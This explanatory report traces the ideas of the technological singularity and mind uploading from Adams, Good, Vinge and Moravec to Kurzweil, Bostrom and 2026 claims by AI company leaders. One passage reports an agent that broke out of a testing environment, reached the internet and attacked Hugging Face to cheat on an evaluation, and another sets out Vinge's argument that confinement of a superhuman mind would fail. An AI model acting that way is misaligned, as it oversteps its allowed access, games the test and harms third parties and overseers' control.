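# Mind uploading and the technological singularity as expectations of AI research

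## What do people mean by the singularity and by mind uploading?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which technological change, driven by machines smarter than people, becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. Mind uploading means transferring or copying a particular person's mind to a computer, in the hope that the person survives. The two ideas are separate, but many people hold both, expecting today's AI to develop into machines that outthink us and make uploading possible. Ray Kurzweil paired similar ideas in his 2005 bestseller *The Singularity Is Near*. He forecast that machine intelligence would overtake humanity's and that people would merge with computers, as *Welcome to the singularity* recounts (Kahn, 2026).

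The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it can mean a point at which a quantity has no finite value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, complains that the term leads people to assume a literal infinity and then dismiss the idea as unphysical. Few if any proponents think that progress will actually become infinite, though their views of the singularity vary a good deal.

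### Three senses of "singularity"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted views of the singularity into three schools in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. Each school has a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Accelerating change is the sense closest to everyday talk about technology. New tools help people make newer tools, so change speeds up, and the recent past understates how much is coming. In the strong version, technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which forecasters can use to date future inventions fairly precisely. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes Kurzweil's definition of this kind, which describes a "future period" of change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. The word "period" suits exponential growth, which doubles a quantity at fixed intervals,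 never reaches infinity, and has no special point on its curve. An observer at any date sees gentle growth behind and steep growth ahead, so on this reading the start date of the singularity is a matter of judgement.

In a second sense, the singularity is a point beyond which prediction fails. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued by analogy that animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works on them, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by first trying things out in their heads. A mind that ran such trials at far higher speeds would be as remote from us as we are from the animals, and we would have no basis for forecasts. Vinge thought such a mind could come from AI, computer networks that "wake up", very close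 links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

The strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. To know where it will move, you would have to play as well as it does. But this example doesn't show total unpredictability, because a weak player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict who will win.

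The intelligence explosion is the most specific of the three, and the only one with an argument that a reader can check step by step. The statistician I. J. Good put the argument forward in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers reconstructs it in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so the machine is better at it than its makers. It can therefore design a better machine than any that people could design, including itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and if each machine uses this ability, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

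Chalmers distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which machines only get faster. Suppose that AI designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of their hardware. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, so infinitely many doublings would fit into that time. If each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years. Chalmers grants that physics rules out infinite speed and intelligence, but both might still go far beyond the human range before reaching a limit.

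Whether the loop keeps growing depends on how much each improvement yields. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers on average 0.9 further improvements of similar size, the total comes to ten, including the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), and the process dies out. If the average stays above one, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

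The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay points out. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong horizon view implies that nobody can make such a forecast, while the strong explosion view implies that progress would be far faster than predicted, because faster minds would be doing the engineering.

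Sandberg counts nine overlapping meanings in the literature and treats accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion as the major groupings. Some of the others are closely related to these, such as technology that improves itself or simply the emergence of superintelligence. Others are quite different. In one, the singularity is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when technological change stops accelerating and begins to slow down, which is nearly the reverse of what most people mean. Sandberg also notes that writers differ over whether the event would be local (one system or small group pulling ahead) or global, and whether it would unfold on the timescale of computers or of human history.

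Two announcements from 2026 show how widely uses of the term can differ. On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, "The singularity is here." *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) uses the term to mean that AI is starting to speed up science as a whole, to the point where people will struggle to keep up. The evidence in the speech came mostly from research, such as drug candidates, laboratory equipment that AI operates remotely, and AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems. Two months earlier, the payments company Stripe (2026) had told its investors that the singularity began on 1 January. Stripe called the term "fuzzy", distanced itself from millenarian forecasts, and said it had simply seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a huge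 increase in the rate at which people start new firms.

One of these claims could be true and the other false. Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis that found 20% growth in one-person firms since 2025 and attributed it to AI tools that let an owner manage without employees. That growth could happen while scientific discovery continued at its old pace, and science could accelerate while the number of new companies stayed flat. Neither claim, even if true, establishes an intelligence explosion, which requires machines that design better machines in a self-sustaining loop.

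### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

A narrow AI system performs one task or a small family of tasks and cannot transfer its ability to others. Deep Blue, for example, played chess better than nearly any human but could do nothing else. A narrow system can be superhuman at what it does, because "narrow" refers only to the range of tasks it can perform.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Definitions differ on which people the system has to match, how many tasks count as "most", and whether those tasks include work in the physical world. Chalmers, for example, sets the bar for human-level AI at the intelligence of an average human, which is much lower than expert-level ability in every field. These differences are large enough to change the answer to whether AGI exists, so readers learn little from a claim that it has arrived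 or is decades away unless the writer defines the term.

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best human experts at almost all intellectual tasks. Chalmers uses a stricter standard: a superintelligence must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He places an intermediate stage between the average human and this level, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The argument for a singularity then has three steps: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to the intermediate stage, and that will lead to superintelligence. Each step is qualified with "absent defeaters", where defeaters are wars or other disasters, a lack of interest, or a deliberate decision to stop. Chalmers also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems, and acknowledges that people might question this.

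Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. Speed alone may not be enough to produce the strong kind. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog, at high speed, would add up to any human insight. Writers who imagine superintelligence as a very quick human researcher are describing the weak kind.

### Mind uploading and whole brain emulation

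*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three of the forms that uploading could take. In destructive uploading, which the brain does not survive, technicians freeze the brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to individual neurons, learn to reproduce what each one does, and replace them one at a time until no biological neurons remain. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original brain intact, perhaps by using a scanner that could record individual synapses from outside the skull. Chalmers wrote that no such technology was on the horizon, and thought that the destructive form might well come first.

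The technical route to an upload is whole brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the internal causal workings of a whole brain at a chosen level of detail. An emulation needs a connectome, which is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. The map alone is not enough to establish how the neurons behave, so an emulation also needs data on brain activity. "Whole" has no standard meaning in this field. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) applies the label to models that include at least 90% of a brain's neurons.

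They also distinguish emulation from simulation, following a framework that Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2008. A simulation matches a system's outputs but may not reproduce the internal processes that cause them, whereas an emulation produces the same outputs by running the same processes.

Their example is a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something plausible. A true emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The two differ because a diary carries too little information to determine which of the many brains that could have written it actually did.

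This is a problem for another form of uploading on Chalmers's list, reconstructing a mind from records. Letters, recordings and messages together hold more information than a diary, but they are also outputs, and a model that fits all of them may still have internal processes that differ from the person's. A chatbot that sounds like a particular person is therefore no evidence that uploading is close.

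An emulation can also be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues define faithfulness separately, as how well the model's predictions match the biological original. A model might have the right kind of internal structure and still get the details wrong, and those details presumably matter to someone who hopes to survive as an upload.

### The expectation as four links

With these terms in place, the popular expectation comes apart into a chain of four links:

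1. Present AI becomes general.
2. General AI speeds up its own development without human help.
3. The resulting science makes it possible to scan and emulate a human brain.
4. The emulation is conscious and is the person.

This report separates the expectation into four links, though none of the writers above does, because the links call for different kinds of evidence and each can hold or fail separately. AI might become general and then improve only as fast as chip factories and human engineers allow. Neuroscientists might emulate a brain after a century of ordinary work, without help from a runaway AI. Zanichelli and colleagues assess the technical side of emulation and explicitly leave aside consciousness and the preservation of personality, so even complete success on their terms would leave the fourth link unsettled. That link involves two questions, which Chalmers puts as whether the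 upload will be conscious and whether it will be me. They are separate because an upload could be conscious and still be a different person.

A singularity, in the sense of an intelligence explosion, requires only the first two links, so someone can confidently expect one and still think that uploading is impossible.

The order is not fixed either, because brain emulation could in principle come first and itself produce AGI. Chalmers uses this possibility to argue that human-level AI is coming. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will have the capacity to emulate it before long (by which he means within centuries), and that an emulation of it would be AI. For this argument he measures intelligence by behaviour, so the emulation would count even if it had no experiences. The fourth link could therefore fail and the first would still hold. An emulation would also be software,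 which people can copy. Sandberg concludes from models of economic growth that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once mental capacity can be copied, whether through AI or brain emulation.

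## How did these ideas become attached to AI research?

The intelligence explosion and mind uploading began as separate ideas. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher then at Stanford University, brought them together in an essay in the late 1970s, two decades before Kurzweil gave the combined story its best-known dates. People working on computers and AI helped create both ideas, although enthusiasts outside the field later did much to spread them.

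### Acceleration without thinking machines

The historian Henry Adams proposed a law of accelerating progress in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography. He measured progress by the usable power from the world's coal output, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Adams checked this rate against ocean steamers. A traveller in 1905 could cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower, and halving this every decade gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. If the doubling continued, Americans alive in 2000 would control unlimited power and think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind".

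Adams added dates in a 1909 essay, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases, each lasting the square root of the one before. The mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. The electric phase would last √300 years, or about 17½ by his reckoning, and end in 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring human thought to its limit in 1921. Adams also tried extending the mechanical phase by a century, which moved the limit to about 2025.

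These dates depend on the unit of time. Measured in months, the mechanical phase lasted 3,600, and the square root of that is 60, or five years. The whole series then ends in 1905, before Adams wrote the essay. He didn't insist on the formula and left physicists to find a better one.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people argue about AI's future, Fisher and Severini (2025) treat Adams as a forerunner who predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams was less definite, and thought the outcome might equally be a very long stationary period. His law also concerned human thought and did not involve thinking machines. Fisher and Severini note that most accounts of the singularity movement overlook him, so he probably anticipated the later writers without influencing them.

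The term "singularity" entered this discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a pioneer of electronic computing who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". This is weak evidence for von Neumann's views. Ulam put the previous remark in quotation marks but not this one, so the word may be Ulam's own. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) said he had written the first draft "in haste". Ulam's sentence about the singularity also concerns technology and ways of life in general. Vinge quoted it in 1993 and conceded that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind.

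### Good's explosion

Alan Turing had already raised the possibility of machines overtaking people. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his 1951 warning that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reproduces another passage from that year, in which Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip us before long and eventually take control.

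I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism for the singularity. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture given at IBM, described a machine good enough to design a better one, at which point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would then take over every problem in science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. Good thought this might lead to utopia or to human extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

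The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which appeared in the technical series *Advances in Computers*. According to Good's own note, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, one of them in the AI sessions of an engineering conference. The intelligence explosion was therefore part of AI's professional literature within ten years of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which historians often treat as the start of the field.

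Good's paper differs from its later reputation in two ways. Much of it concerns the brain, because Good believed that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of human thought, or of both. He drew on the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons acting together embody ideas. Good also claimed that the machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit this condition when they quote him. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* ends the quotation just before that clause, even though the institute exists to study the control problem.

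Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Journalists were also linking AI to old fears. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) told *Fortune* readers that AI was giving substance to the fears behind Frankenstein's monster and the sorcerer's apprentice.

### Vinge adds competition

In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge called a January 1983 magazine column "my first in-print fling at the Singularity". The column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. Vinge, who wrote science fiction, also said in it that the coming change made it impossible to write realistically about an interstellar future.

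Ten years later, Vinge presented a fuller argument at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. Fisher and Severini find three mechanisms in it: accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition. The first two were familiar, but competition was new to his case. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or artistic advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets there first. In his view, governments could understand and fear the danger and still be unable to stop.

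Vinge used similar reasoning against safety measures. Rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less capable, so competition would favour unrestrained versions. He thought confinement would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely find a way out.

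Even if competition kept people trying, they might not succeed. Vinge recognized this, and wrote that the singularity will happen *if* it can. He mentioned a 1992 workshop at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people had assumed, which might leave the computers of the day ten billion times too weak. In that case, Vinge expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the design work needed to continue it. Otherwise, he said, he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

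Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence did not include uploading. To keep people involved, he mainly proposed "intelligence amplification", closer cooperation between people and computers, perhaps eventually through direct links to the brain.

### Moravec's surgeon

Uploading appeared in fiction before anyone proposed a procedure. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel *The City and the Stars* (1956), a computer stores the citizens of a city and periodically gives them new bodies. The gerontologist George Martin suggested in 1971 that people might preserve brains at low temperature until scientists could read the brains' contents into computers. Freitas (1979) asked in *Xenology* whether extraterrestrials might transfer their personalities into nearly indestructible artificial bodies, and saw no technical objection in principle.

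Moravec connected uploading to AI in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he wrote at Stanford in the late 1970s. He began with hardware, assuming that a human nervous system has 40 billion neurons, each of which either fires or doesn't and can switch about once a millisecond. That gives 40 trillion bits per second, about a million times the capacity of the KA-10, a large computer of the period. The price of an electronic switch had been falling tenfold every five years, and Moravec expected it to fall even faster over the next five. He concluded that a million dollars would buy human-equivalent hardware within ten years.

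If software kept pace, these machines could work as programmers and engineers and improve their own designs, so each generation would be smarter and cheaper than the last. This is essentially Good's loop. Moravec thought this intelligence explosion would leave people hopelessly behind, so he offered uploading to "the egomaniacs among us" who wanted to keep up.

He developed the procedure in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, describes it step by step:

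1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient and places a hand covered with microscopic instruments on the brain.
2. The instruments scan the top few millimetres, recording the chemical structure of the tissue and the signals passing between its neurons.
3. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, runs it on a nearby computer, and adjusts it until its signals almost perfectly match those of the tissue.
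4. The patient presses a button that temporarily substitutes the program's output for the tissue's, and should notice no difference.
5. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant cells, and moves on to the next layer.

Once the skull is empty, the surgeon withdraws the hand, the old body dies, and the patient wakes up in an artificial one. The upload can then run a thousand times faster, make backups, or exist in several copies, which could later merge their memories. The Stanford essay had used clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers, but it already included the button, the faster speed and the copies.

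In this scenario, the surgeon needs good scanners and also "a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture" to turn measurements into a working program. Moravec did not explain how anyone would acquire that understanding. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he nevertheless called such procedures "real, highly desirable, possibilities", though he allowed readers to treat them as thought experiments. A reviewer of *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books found the surgery scene one of the book's "more horrific" passages.

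### Hanson's economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson reversed the usual order of events in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He supposed that AI might prove so difficult that scientists would learn to upload people before they could write human-level software. He compared uploading to "porting" a program, or moving it to a new kind of computer, which programmers can do without understanding how the program works as a whole, provided they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, scientists would need good models of small brain parts and a record of each part's state and connections, but no theory of intelligence. This requires much less than Good's or Moravec's approach, though Hanson acknowledged that a good enough model of the parts might be hard to find.

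Hanson then considered what copying would do to the economy. An upload who works as a contract lawyer might be willing to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to make its life worth living. Lenders could pay for the copy's hardware and recover the money from its wages. The lawyer would keep making copies until wages fell to the lowest level she would accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers might then be copies of her. Even a few people willing to be copied on these terms could transform a profession, since new copies need no childhood or training. Hanson expected wages to fall while total wealth rose. The result would be abrupt social change without an intelligence explosion.

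His essay appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine of the extropians, a group of transhumanists centred in California. Transhumanists want technology to lift human limits such as ageing, death and the capacity of the brain.

### Kurzweil's timetable

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his work on text and speech recognition, combined these separate proposals into a single timetable. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that human and machine thinking would largely merge by the end of the century. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) kept the 2029 date, placed uploading in the 2030s and set the singularity at 2045. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept the 2029 and 2045 dates. Kurzweil derived the dates from his law of accelerating returns, the claim that successive technologies together produce steady exponential progress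 even though each one levels off.

Fisher and Severini point out that Kurzweil's singularity consists of a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Good had predicted that machines would leave us behind, and Vinge that they might exterminate us, but Kurzweil's readers could expect to take part. Moravec had already offered something similar. His Stanford essay ended with a merged mind that might convert the universe into "an extended thinking entity", much as Kurzweil expected intelligence to spread from Earth and saturate the universe. Kurzweil added a schedule short enough that middle-aged readers could hope to live to see the singularity.

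These forecasts rely on nanotechnology for most of their physical steps. The engineer K. Eric Drexler had popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described molecular machines that build objects atom by atom. Hanson used Drexler's designs for nanomechanical computers to calculate that an upload could inhabit a body seven millimetres tall and think about 260 times faster than a person. Kurzweil gave nanotechnology a larger role, predicting that billions of robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries, scan it from inside, and connect living neurons to computers. His path from AI to uploading depends on these robots to scan the brain, however intelligent machines become.

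### From mailing lists to laboratories

The extropians brought many of these people together. Moravec, by then at Carnegie Mellon University, presented *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994) at their first conference. This shows a roboticist taking his ideas to the movement, but it is not evidence that the movement influenced his laboratory. The extropians also ran an email list whose members included Hanson, Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They questioned Vinge's claims. In *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, one contributor argues that even if we were like ants to a posthuman mind, we might still predict some of its behaviour, as ants can predict some of ours.

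Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to hasten superintelligent AI, but he soon came to see such AI as dangerous, and the institute turned to making it safe. It also moved away from Kurzweil's style of forecasting, stating that it did not know when an intelligence explosion would occur and that AI was mainly a software problem that would not "fall to Moore's Law". In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

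From 2006, the institute held annual Singularity Summits, with Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel as early supporters. Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008, took over the summits in 2012. It mainly offered courses on emerging technology to entrepreneurs and executives and was never an AI laboratory.

There is evidence that the singularity movement influenced DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Legg has said in interviews that reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines* helped to persuade him that human-level AI was likely within decades. The Singularity Institute's Canadian branch awarded him a prize for his doctoral research on machine superintelligence. He and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, and the journalist Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021) how they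 used the event to meet Peter Thiel, whose firm became an early investor. DeepMind's early technical work, however, came from machine learning and neuroscience, and nothing in this history suggests that its methods came from singularity writers.

The link to OpenAI depends more on one founder's testimony. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Although a short social media post written more than seven years after that decision is weaker evidence than a record from 2015 would be, Altman was in a position to know.

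Kurzweil joined Google in 2012 to work on language understanding. His appointment shows that the company valued him as an engineer, but not necessarily that its managers shared his forecasts.

### Bostrom drops the word

Bostrom, who had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, avoided the term "singularity" in *Superintelligence* (2014) because he thought it had too many meanings and had acquired an almost millenarian aura. He preferred "intelligence explosion" but kept much of the older argument. He considered five paths to superintelligence: AI, whole brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and networks. Four of these match Vinge's list, and the other, emulation, is the uploading that Moravec and Hanson had described. Like Vinge, he discussed competition, describing a race between projects that might neglect safety to win.

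The book did make the argument with less confidence. Fisher and Severini contrast Vinge's claim of inevitability with the more cautious position Bostrom had set out in 2009, that a radical transformation of humanity depended on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both were likely but not certain. Fisher and Severini suspect that, despite this caution, Bostrom still believed history has a direction.

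*Superintelligence* reached people who could fund and build AI. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for the journal *Futures*, judged it clearer and more rigorous than earlier books on the subject. He also reported that Elon Musk, who had publicly recommended it, had given $10 million for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom. Altman recommended the book on his blog in February 2015. That December, he and Musk helped found OpenAI, which discussed human-level AI in its announcement but did not mention a singularity.

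### Researchers who rejected the association

Many AI researchers rejected these ideas. In 2008 and 2009 the field's main American professional society convened a panel on AI's long-term future, led by its president, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz. The panel reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and a "coming singularity", although it recommended further research on keeping complex systems under control. In a 2024 critique, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former transhumanist, objected to the politics of transhumanism. According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Gebru and Torres consider the transhumanism behind much AI optimism less a scientific position than an ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics.

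Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, answered the central argument in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He borrowed Vinge's example of a dog that thinks faster but still won't play chess to argue that faster hardware need not produce greater intelligence. Walsh also distinguished being able to do a task from being able to get better at it. A program might improve at translation without improving at designing translation programs, and Good's loop depends on machines that keep improving at design. Walsh accepted that machines might reach and exceed human ability, but thought that each further improvement might be harder to find than the last.

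## Who expects a singularity or mind uploading now?

In 2026, the leaders of several AI and technology companies said publicly that the singularity had begun. They did not all mean the same thing by it, and most of them said little or nothing about mind uploading. AI researchers seem to be more divided, at least about an intelligence explosion. There is less evidence about what the public expects, partly because pollsters often ask people what they want from AI rather than what they think will happen.

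### Musk and Altman

In January 2026, Elon Musk said on the *Moonshots* podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". Musk runs the carmaker Tesla, the AI company xAI and the brain-implant company Neuralink. He was speaking to Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil. LaPresse (2026) reports that Musk compared the singularity to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. As evidence, he said that AI is growing "exponentially" because of better algorithms, chips and data. This would support the claim that change is accelerating, but not that we have passed a point of no return.

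Musk has since used the word in other ways. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that in February he described a social network where AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity. By the end of July he was writing, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity," according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). But being superhuman at many things falls well short of superintelligence, and it doesn't show that machines are designing better machines. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, notes that Musk had earlier predicted AGI by 2025 and then moved the date to 2026.

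In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that we are "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". He used the idea of a singularity in all three of the senses that Yudkowsky separated. An event horizon suggests that prediction fails, yet Altman made several dated predictions, including AI systems that find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that do tasks in the real world in 2027. He also described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is the accelerating-change view. Finally, he suggested that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be its use in AI research, since progress would be much faster if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month.

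That last point is the start of an argument for an intelligence explosion. Altman called human researchers' use of AI tools "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but he did not claim that machines were already running the process by themselves. He also described two feedback loops outside research. The economic value of AI pays for more infrastructure to run it, and robots might eventually build more robots and data centres by operating a whole supply chain, from mining to chip factories.

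Altman's evidence was fairly thin. He reported that scientists say AI has made them two or three times more productive, and that hundreds of millions of people rely on ChatGPT every day. People can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and a product can be popular without speeding up its own development.

The essay is called "gentle" because Altman expects people to adapt. He wrote that in the 2030s they will still love their families and swim in lakes, and that each new wonder will soon seem routine. His claim is difficult to test because he predicts a world that looks ordinary. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) observes in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that anyone who accepts this version of the singularity could treat each new AI capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

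Altman dropped most of the qualifications on the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said, adding that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had discussed superintelligence over lunch without expecting to see it themselves. The interview appeared just after an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed testing environment, reached the internet, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an internal OpenAI evaluation.

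Some people took the incident as a sign that Altman was right. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group disagreed, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve not only losing control of an AI but also the AI setting its own goals and being able to sustain itself. This agent was still working on a task people had assigned it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Jackson's test is stricter than most definitions of the singularity. Good's loop, for example, could run on machines that people had told to design their successors. But the incident doesn't show that loop either, because breaking into a computer system is a different skill from designing a better AI.

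The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims, rejects Altman's and Musk's announcements in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complains that Altman's essay contradicts itself and, fairly, that it never defines "singularity". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when the default is that it won't be. One can share this objection and still expect something enormous to come.

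### Evidence from science and from business

Jack Clark of Anthropic defines the singularity by whether people can keep up with science, a clearer definition than Musk or Altman has given. He says in *Import AI 480*, an issue of his newsletter, that we are in the early stages of the singularity.

In his October speech to the International Monetary Fund, Clark supported the claim partly with test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many academic fields, the best score had risen from 8% in January 2025 to 67.7%. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematical problems, it had risen from 2% in late 2024 to 94%. He also described TheoPhysEval, a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers looked into its mistakes, the model kept responding that some of the official answers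 were wrong, and in several cases the physicists then found subtle errors in their own calculations. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

Clark argued that work at the frontier of science requires creativity. If AI systems are creative enough to succeed there, he expects them to succeed in many other fields, including AI research, where the effect on innovation could be "explosive". The weak part of this argument is the step from test scores to discovery. Someone chose the 50 physics problems and knew, or thought they knew, the answers, whereas scientists also have to decide which problems are worth working on and often have to wait for experiments.

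A stronger example appeared in Clark's newsletter a few weeks later. Physical Superintelligence, a start-up, used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008 and concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. This is much closer to what Clark means by the singularity, because machines produced new knowledge that people then had to work to understand.

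Mathematics is an unusually favourable case, though, because a computer can check the result within the same project. Clark acknowledged that other sciences are slower. He told the IMF that having many proposed drugs would be of little use if researchers could test only a handful, and that the world has too few laboratories for the experiments people already want to run. He also said that models from Anthropic's economists could yield a projected US economy of $44 trillion by 2030, but only on the assumption that AI can complete a broad range of tasks by itself and spreads quickly. That figure illustrates what a singularity might do to the economy, but it isn't evidence that one has started.

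Stripe's founders relied on business data, and the company later gave Kahn more detail than was in their August letter to investors. The number of companies incorporating through Atlas, Stripe's service for setting up Delaware corporations, had more than doubled since January. New sign-ups to Stripe were up 50% on the previous year, its largest jump ever, and the median new customer was earning 50% more than the previous year's new customers had at the same stage.

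The letter also announced that Stripe was buying OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to different AI models. OpenRouter's traffic had been growing by 9% a week since the start of the year. At that rate, traffic doubles about every eight weeks and would have grown roughly seventeenfold between 1 January and the date of the letter.

These numbers are striking, but they come from Stripe, whose customers include most of the leading AI firms. Its business would grow in any AI investment boom, whether or not technology was about to outrun human understanding. Stripe acknowledged "selection effects", since innovative businesses are more likely to choose its services. The national figures are less dramatic. The Nasdaq analysis that found a rise in one-person firms also found that larger companies were forming at roughly the same rate as before. Gizmodo considered the growth in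 new firms the only meaningful evidence in the letter, and questioned why a payments company should make such an announcement.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that Stripe also presented private ownership as an advantage during a singularity, which suggests that it will not sell shares to the public soon. Stripe was therefore using the singularity partly as a reason for investors to accept that it was already private.

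### Hassabis in the foothills

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has been more cautious. He closed Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying we are in "the foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor that he and his colleagues had "debated it back and forth" beforehand.

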